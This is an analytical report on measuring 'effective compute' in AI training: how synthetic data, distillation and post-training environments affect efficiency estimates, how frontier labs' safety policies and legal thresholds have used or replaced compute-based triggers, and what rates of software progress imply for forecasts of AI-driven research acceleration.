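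The mistake can hide a poor use of compute. Suppose the gain would have been 4 with ordinary text, so that synthetic text seems to have raised it to 5. If the developer had instead used the extra 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain on ordinary text, effective compute would have been 4 × 9.6 × 10^24 = 3.8 × 10^25, slightly more than the developer actually got. Generating the text is worthwhile if the developer also uses it for a second model or has run out of good ordinary text.

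According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining it. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Including that compute in the total would reduce a fivefold efficiency gain measured on pretraining alone to fourfold. Epoch AI's compute estimates leave out synthetic data generation, so studies that rely on them attribute some of the effect of that compute to better software.

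### Distillation and the missing teacher

Distillation can look even more efficient, because the usual count includes only the student's training compute. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of its teacher BERT's average score on a set of nine language tests. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3% of BERT's.

That 3% appears to come from comparing DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later model in the BERT family, rather than with BERT, its teacher. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that DistilBERT was trained on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. This is 2.9% of the 24,576 chip-hours it gives for RoBERTa, which was trained on 1,024 V100s for a day. The paper doesn't give the training compute for BERT itself, so the saving relative to BERT could be much smaller than the usual figure of 30-fold or more.

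DistilBERT also benefited from BERT's training through its starting parameters, which Sanh and colleagues copied from every second layer of the teacher. Starting from random parameters instead lowered the average score by 3.7 points, more than removing any one part of the training objective did.

To see the effect of leaving out the teacher, suppose the invented model teaches a student with 10 billion parameters by supplying next-token probabilities for 12 trillion tokens of text. Suppose also that the student performs like a reference-recipe model trained with 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.

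| Compute counted | Total (FLOP) | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.2 × 10^23 | 20 |
| Also running the teacher | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Also pretraining the teacher | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 |

Running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, because the teacher is ten times larger. A developer that already has the teacher can reasonably ignore the compute used to pretrain it, but not the compute used to run it.

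A gain of 20 from distillation doesn't let the developer train a much better model by applying the same method to a bigger budget, as a gain of 20 normally would. With 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the student's effective compute would be 1.44 × 10^26, but the teacher's is only 3.6 × 10^25 and the developer has nothing better for the student to imitate. Epoch AI says that distillation shifts the curve of ability against compute to the left, but that a developer whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP can't use it to reach higher abilities with another 10^25. The definition of effective compute partly fails here, because a gain is supposed to both reduce the compute needed for a given ability and raise the ability reached with a given amount of compute.

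Distillation can still help extend the frontier when combined with other methods. A teacher that thinks for longer can write better answers for a student to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that this will be one source of training data above the level of human experts. In that case, much of the new ability comes from the compute used for the teacher's extra thinking, so that compute should be counted.

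The limit matters less for developers behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation could cut the compute they need several-fold across a broad range of tests. That would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage but not eliminate it.

### A rule for counting each operation once

An analyst can prevent double counting by deciding which computation to include and applying the same list to the new recipe and the reference recipe before calculating the gain.

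Anyone who later adds an item to the new recipe's total has to recalculate both the gain and any data factor. If the invented model's data factor is 3 when the total covers only pretraining, it falls to 2.25 when the total also covers generating the synthetic text.

The legal rules differ on which compute for synthetic data and teachers counts toward the total, and any of them would work here if applied consistently. If the reference recipe uses no synthetic data or teacher, a developer can't inflate effective compute by changing which items are counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats resistance to gaming as a general requirement for compute accounting.

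For distillation, a developer should report the gain both with and without counting the compute used to pretrain the teacher. If several models share a dataset, the developer should say how many models share it and how it divided the compute used to make the dataset among them.

Hardware improvements can also be counted twice. Byrnes imagines a company that buys chips with faster low-precision arithmetic, then adapts its software to use it, cutting costs by a factor of 1.3. The company might call this algorithmic progress, but anyone tracking its hardware would already have counted the chips' higher speed.

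### A data factor depends on the task

Data that teaches one skill can greatly improve scores on tests of that skill while barely helping on other tests. The Pile, for example, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Patel and Han found that it did much worse than the older OpenWebText on their benchmarks, which are mostly in everyday English. Its data factor on those tests would be below 1, though part of that estimate relies on extrapolation. The order might well reverse on a test of programming or patent law, and Patel and Han expect coding benchmarks would have produced very different numbers.

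Distillation gives similarly uneven results. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, the apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond but several orders of magnitude on MATH, according to Epoch AI. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH, not far below R1's 97%, but 34% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 72% and guessing would give 25%. DistilBERT's 97% is also an average over uneven results. It scored 1.4 points below BERT on judging the sentiment of film reviews, but 9.4 points below on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

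A developer should therefore report a range over several yardsticks. If most of the invented model's synthetic text is code, its gains might look like this.

| Yardstick | Gain | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 1.5 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Loss on a fixed collection of web text | 3 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Broad benchmark index | 5 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Programming tasks | 12 | 8.6 × 10^25 |

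A fair summary would be "5 on a broad index, and from 1.5 for translation to 12 for programming". Naming the tests is as important as giving the numbers, because a user who wants a translator should expect little benefit from the new data.

The developer should choose the tests before seeing the results, and include at least one for a skill it didn't target and one written after it built the dataset. If the reference recipe can't reach the new model's score at any scale, the developer should note that in the table instead of reporting a huge extrapolated gain.

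### Expert demonstrations and training environments

In post-training, data often means expert demonstrations or reinforcement learning environments. An environment consists of a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to grade the result. It has no fixed number of tokens, because the model writes new text on every attempt. A hundred attempts at one coding task might produce a million tokens, and a thousand attempts at the same task might produce ten million.

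The token count of demonstrations is a poor measure of their value. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. That is one three-thousandth of the invented model's training text.

Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. A factor that converts tokens into reference-quality tokens can account for quantity and quality. Coverage means showing the model something that its existing data lacks. One of Forethought's examples is building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Existing data may contain many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an expert builds one step by step. More finished spreadsheets might never teach the process, so a conversion factor between the two kinds of data would not make sense. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to supply demonstrations of this kind.

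The value of an environment also depends on the model being trained in it. A model can't learn from tasks it always fails, because it never gets a reward, or from tasks it has already mastered. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time for a model as small as GPT-2. The same environments could have a gain of 1 for one model and 10 for another.

With a suitable model, the effect can be very large. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from about 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took much less compute than pretraining its base model, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. These gains come from a combination of environments, training algorithms and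 longer answers, so they can't be credited to data alone.

The invented model trained on 1 trillion tokens of its own attempts, using 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If we counted those tokens as ordinary text, they would raise effective compute by about 8%. Suppose the model's ability instead rose by 0.39 units. With the average Llama slope, that gain would raise effective compute about tenfold, from 3.6 × 10^25 to roughly 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Across the range of slopes, the increase would be between 7-fold and 26-fold.

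Double counting can also occur with model-generated environments. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate whole environments, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. If the gain includes the benefit of those environments, anyone who adds the compute used to generate them to the total has to recalculate the gain, as with synthetic text.

### Putting a price on post-training data

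Recent figures show how much work companies are putting into environments, but not how much ability models gain from them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a February 2026 report from the data company Scale AI that almost half of its new model-training projects involved environments. That is a share of projects, which may differ greatly in size and usefulness.

Patel and Han suggest inferring the value of data from how much labs spend on it compared with compute and researchers. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the invented model's pretraining cost about $10 million. If its developer spent another $10 million on environments instead of doubling the pretraining compute, it presumably expected them to at least double effective compute.

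This gives a rough minimum for what the buyer expected to get, rather than what it actually got. The estimate doesn't hold if the developer couldn't obtain more chips at that price, and it is too high if the developer planned to use the environments for several models. Spending also tends to reflect the value of the last environment bought, although the first few may have been worth far more.

Prices could also change as models improve. Today developers can buy demonstrations from people who are better than the model at a task. Forethought argues that raising data quality will become harder once models surpass the best humans, because developers will have to create better examples instead of collecting existing expertise. It doesn't expect progress to stop, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it.

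Until there is a reliable price, developers can measure the effect directly. They can test the model before and after post-training on the same benchmarks, with the same limit on tokens per answer, and convert the difference into reference compute. To isolate the effect of the environments, they would need to repeat post-training with an older set of environments, keeping the algorithm and compute the same. They should report the compute and money spent on data alongside the result, since neither can be worked out from a token count.

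## Where effective compute is used

Three leading AI companies used to use growth in effective compute to help decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. Their newer policies use other triggers. Laws in the EU, California and New York set their thresholds in raw FLOP, although there is a case for adjusting them to account for better methods. Forecasters rely on effective compute most, and their conclusions about self-improving AI depend heavily on how fast they think software progresses.

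### Triggers for safety tests

AI companies publish policies on how they test models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A full round of tests is slow (Anthropic allowed about a month), so a company needs a rule for when a model has changed enough to test again. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such rules in nine of twelve company policies. The early rules of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used effective compute.

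| Policy | Rise in effective compute | Other trigger | Definition of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | Three months of fine-tuning | A performance measure based on scaling laws |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4× | Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | The increase in a baseline model's training compute that would give the same performance |

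OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is the least clear. It lists algorithmic breakthroughs as a separate trigger, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's effective compute already included better algorithms. The wording also varied. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a summary of OpenAI's promise to test at every doubling "during training runs". In the invented model's 21-day run on 10,000 chips, the last doubling of compute would take ten and a half days.

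The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes effective compute as a single measure that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Google estimated that a sixfold rise would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the Chinchilla formula, in which the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.45, but only if all of the rise comes from physical compute. Google did not name a reference recipe or the tests that would measure performance. To provide a safety margin, it said it would make its warning tests easy enough that a model would pass them while still a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a dangerous ability.

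Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, omitted the word "effective" and reported the trigger for new tests as a sixfold increase in the compute used for training. A company that doubled its training compute and made its algorithms three times as efficient would have to run new tests under Google's actual rule, which counts effective compute, but not under the rule as reported.

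Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) comes closest to a usable definition. Effective compute rises K-fold when a pretrained model improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It had no way to convert fine-tuning and better prompting into effective compute, so it counted progress on those in months.

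Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would not train another of equal or greater ability, which it defined as a model with at least as much effective compute as the first.

Whether a model sets off these triggers depends on the choice of tests. Suppose a company has already tested a model trained with the reference recipe and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and then trains the invented model with the same raw compute. Using the made-up gains from the previous section, effective compute rises by a factor of 3 when measured by loss on web text, which exceeds only OpenAI's multiple. It rises by a factor of 5 on a broad benchmark index, which exceeds both OpenAI's and Anthropic's multiples, and by a factor of 12 on programming tasks, which exceeds all three.

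The multiples also imply different intervals between tests. Anthropic cited yearly growth of 4.2× in training compute and 2.8× in the efficiency of language-model algorithms, or about 12× combined. At that rate, effective compute doubles in about three and a half months, quadruples in seven and grows sixfold in nine. Google's three-month fine-tuning rule would therefore usually have applied well before its compute rule.

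### What replaced the triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) mentions the 4× rule only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of deciding that certain risks are significantly greater than before. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly".

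OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the doubling rule with one based mainly on deployment. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any AI agent that is substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. It also tests distilled models and minor updates if their abilities rise unexpectedly. One likely reason for the change is that, according to OpenAI, advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. A trigger that mostly tracks pretraining would miss those advances.

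Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls for a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions of the model, Google checks whether abilities have changed materially, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. Google still sets its warning levels with a safety margin, but no longer expresses the margin as a multiple of effective compute.

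OpenAI's actions in 2026 show how it now responds to evidence of ability. In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold because of a security incident and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, could carry out very advanced cyberattacks (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also began to require closer monitoring of training for any model at least as capable as an earlier model, Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that Astra had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI handles legal compute thresholds separately, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

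The newer rules deal better with reasoning models and post-training, which the old multiples covered badly or not at all. But "significantly more capable" leaves more to the company's judgement than 4× did, at least on paper. The new rules also depend more on release dates, whereas a compute trigger can require a test during a training run, before anyone has decided whether to release the model.

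### Effective compute as a speed limit

Anthropic still uses a form of effective compute to define a dangerous acceleration in AI research. In its 2025 policy, the highest threshold for automated research was two years of normal progress in one year. Anthropic estimated normal progress at 35× a year by multiplying 4.2× for training compute, 2.8× for algorithms and an informal estimate of 3× for post-training. Two years of progress at that rate would be about 1,000×.

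That figure depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Multiplying Anthropic's 2.8× and 3× gives about 8.4× a year for all software. If software progress were actually 3× a year, effective compute would grow about 160× in two years, compared with about 7,000× if it were 20× a year.

The 2026 policy keeps the idea of doubled progress but applies it to models' overall abilities. Its example assumes 3× a year from compute and 3× from algorithms, so normal progress is 9× a year and doubled progress is 81×. The threshold also requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources had slowed. It said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

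### Should legal thresholds use it?

The argument for using effective compute in law is that thresholds set in raw FLOP can miss capable models trained with better methods. If the invented model's developer leaves out the compute for synthetic data, as the Joint Research Centre experts would allow, its total is 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But its effective compute is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it performs like an older model well above the threshold. This problem may already exist, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable available, reportedly fell below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

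The first difficulty is that effective compute cannot be measured before training, because it depends on how well the finished model performs. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before pretraining starts, as EU rules require, but they could only predict its effective compute from smaller runs, and gains measured on small models can change with scale.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because a regulator would need details of the new recipe and data to check a developer's figure directly, and companies guard these closely. The regulator could instead test the finished model and estimate how much compute a reference recipe would have needed to match its scores. But then the legal threshold would in effect be on test scores, and it would be simpler to write those scores into the law than to convert them into FLOP.

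That conversion would also need a reference recipe and a set of tests that everyone accepts, and neither exists. Even with both, the result would be far less precise than the 30% accuracy the European Commission expects for raw compute. Estimates of the invented model's effective compute based on the three Llama families range from 2.8 × 10^25 to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so if a law set its threshold at 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP, the developer could honestly argue that the model was above or below it.

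In a 2024 paper on compute thresholds in regulation, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend raw training compute as a first filter. It is easy to quantify, developers know it early, and outsiders can partly verify it. They accept that it is an imperfect measure of risk, so they would use it to select models for closer examination and then use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. They also want regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changes. Effective compute might predict ability better, but it would lack most of raw compute's advantages as a first filter.

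Erben and colleagues, writing for the Joint Research Centre, also prefer to keep counting raw operations and adjust the threshold. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch only the leading models has to rise as training runs grow. Suppose both thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP, software improves 3× a year and the largest runs grow 5× a year. After three years, the first threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the second 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

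Erben and colleagues chose the second aim when they proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A higher threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it captures the most advanced models only if they also used the most compute. If the reports about Anthropic's models are right, this threshold would miss some of the models it was intended to cover. The Commission can designate such models individually, which seems more practical than an effective-compute threshold.

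### How forecasts combine hardware and software

Forecasters multiply the growth in physical compute by the growth from software progress, or add the logarithms of the two. They can then estimate when effective compute will reach the level at which they expect a new ability to appear.

This simple sum treats software progress as something that happens at a fixed rate. In reality it comes from research, which takes people and experiments, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work. Economists' models of innovation offer a way to include this:

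growth rate of A = k × I^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, I is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ gives the benefit of extra effort, and β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is the return to research effort, r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

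The value of r matters most if AI systems take over the research. Better software then lets the same chips do more research, so I grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for I in the first formula gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than research effort, and progress slows down.

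The estimate of r depends directly on the assumed rate of software progress. The table uses a made-up figure of 3× a year for past growth in research effort and sets λ to 1. The last column shows how long each doubling of software efficiency takes relative to the one before, once AI does all the research.

| Assumed software progress per year | r | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han's small models) | 0.41 | 2.7 times as long |
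| 3× | 1.0 | the same |
| 10× | 2.1 | 70% as long |
| 20× | 2.7 | 64% as long |

The published rates therefore vary enough to allow for either a slowdown or a runaway acceleration. The growth of research effort is just as uncertain, because research effort could mean the number of researchers, the compute for their experiments, or a mixture of the two.

### Does compute limit an acceleration?

Anson Ho's work for Epoch AI suggests two corrections to older forecasts, with opposite effects. Many of those forecasts assumed software progress of about 3× a year, and he now thinks 10× is more likely. For the same growth in research effort, faster progress means a higher r, which makes a self-sustaining acceleration more likely. But if some gains depend on scale, part of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than from research. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would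 not get that part, so compute would become a bottleneck.

Forethought's figures for scale-dependent algorithms suggest how much this could matter. In these figures, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400× (3.5× a year) with growing training compute and 155× (1.9× a year) with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. With research effort growing 3× a year, r would be 1.13 in the first case and 0.57 in the second.

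The two corrections could nearly cancel out. In Forethought's figures, holding compute fixed roughly halves the gain on a logarithmic scale. Halving the r of 2.1 that corresponds to 10× a year leaves about 1.06, barely above the dividing line. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because laboratories that stopped adding chips today would still train at the scale of current frontier models, not at 10^18 FLOP. They would keep the large gains that recent methods give at that scale and could test new methods there.

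Experiments could create a second compute bottleneck, because a million AI researchers would soon run out of chips for testing their ideas. Suppose researchers and experimental compute contribute equally, so that research effort I is the square root of their product. If the number of chips is fixed, better software acts through only half the exponent λ, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. More efficient training would ease this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but tests of methods that help only at large scale would still require large runs.

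### Does data limit it?

In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This raises the question of whether AI researchers could keep improving data as fast as algorithms. They could redesign an optimiser without new information from the outside world, but they might have to wait for people to demonstrate unfamiliar work, or for real projects to run for months, before they could train models on those tasks.

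In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Forethought argued that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Its points about longer thinking and easier checking are most convincing for mathematics and programming, where computers can check much of the work. They are less convincing for skills such as running a company, where it may take years to see that a decision was good.

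As a rough calculation, suppose software progress is 10× a year, with an r of 2.1, and better data accounts for 66% of it. If data stopped improving, r would fall to 0.71 and progress would slow. If data improvements continued at half the usual return, r would be about 1.4 and progress would still accelerate, ignoring any limit on compute. The 66% comes from very small models, so the true share at the frontier could be quite different. Forethought's conclusion would be much harder to defend if Patel and Han's doubts about synthetic text are right.
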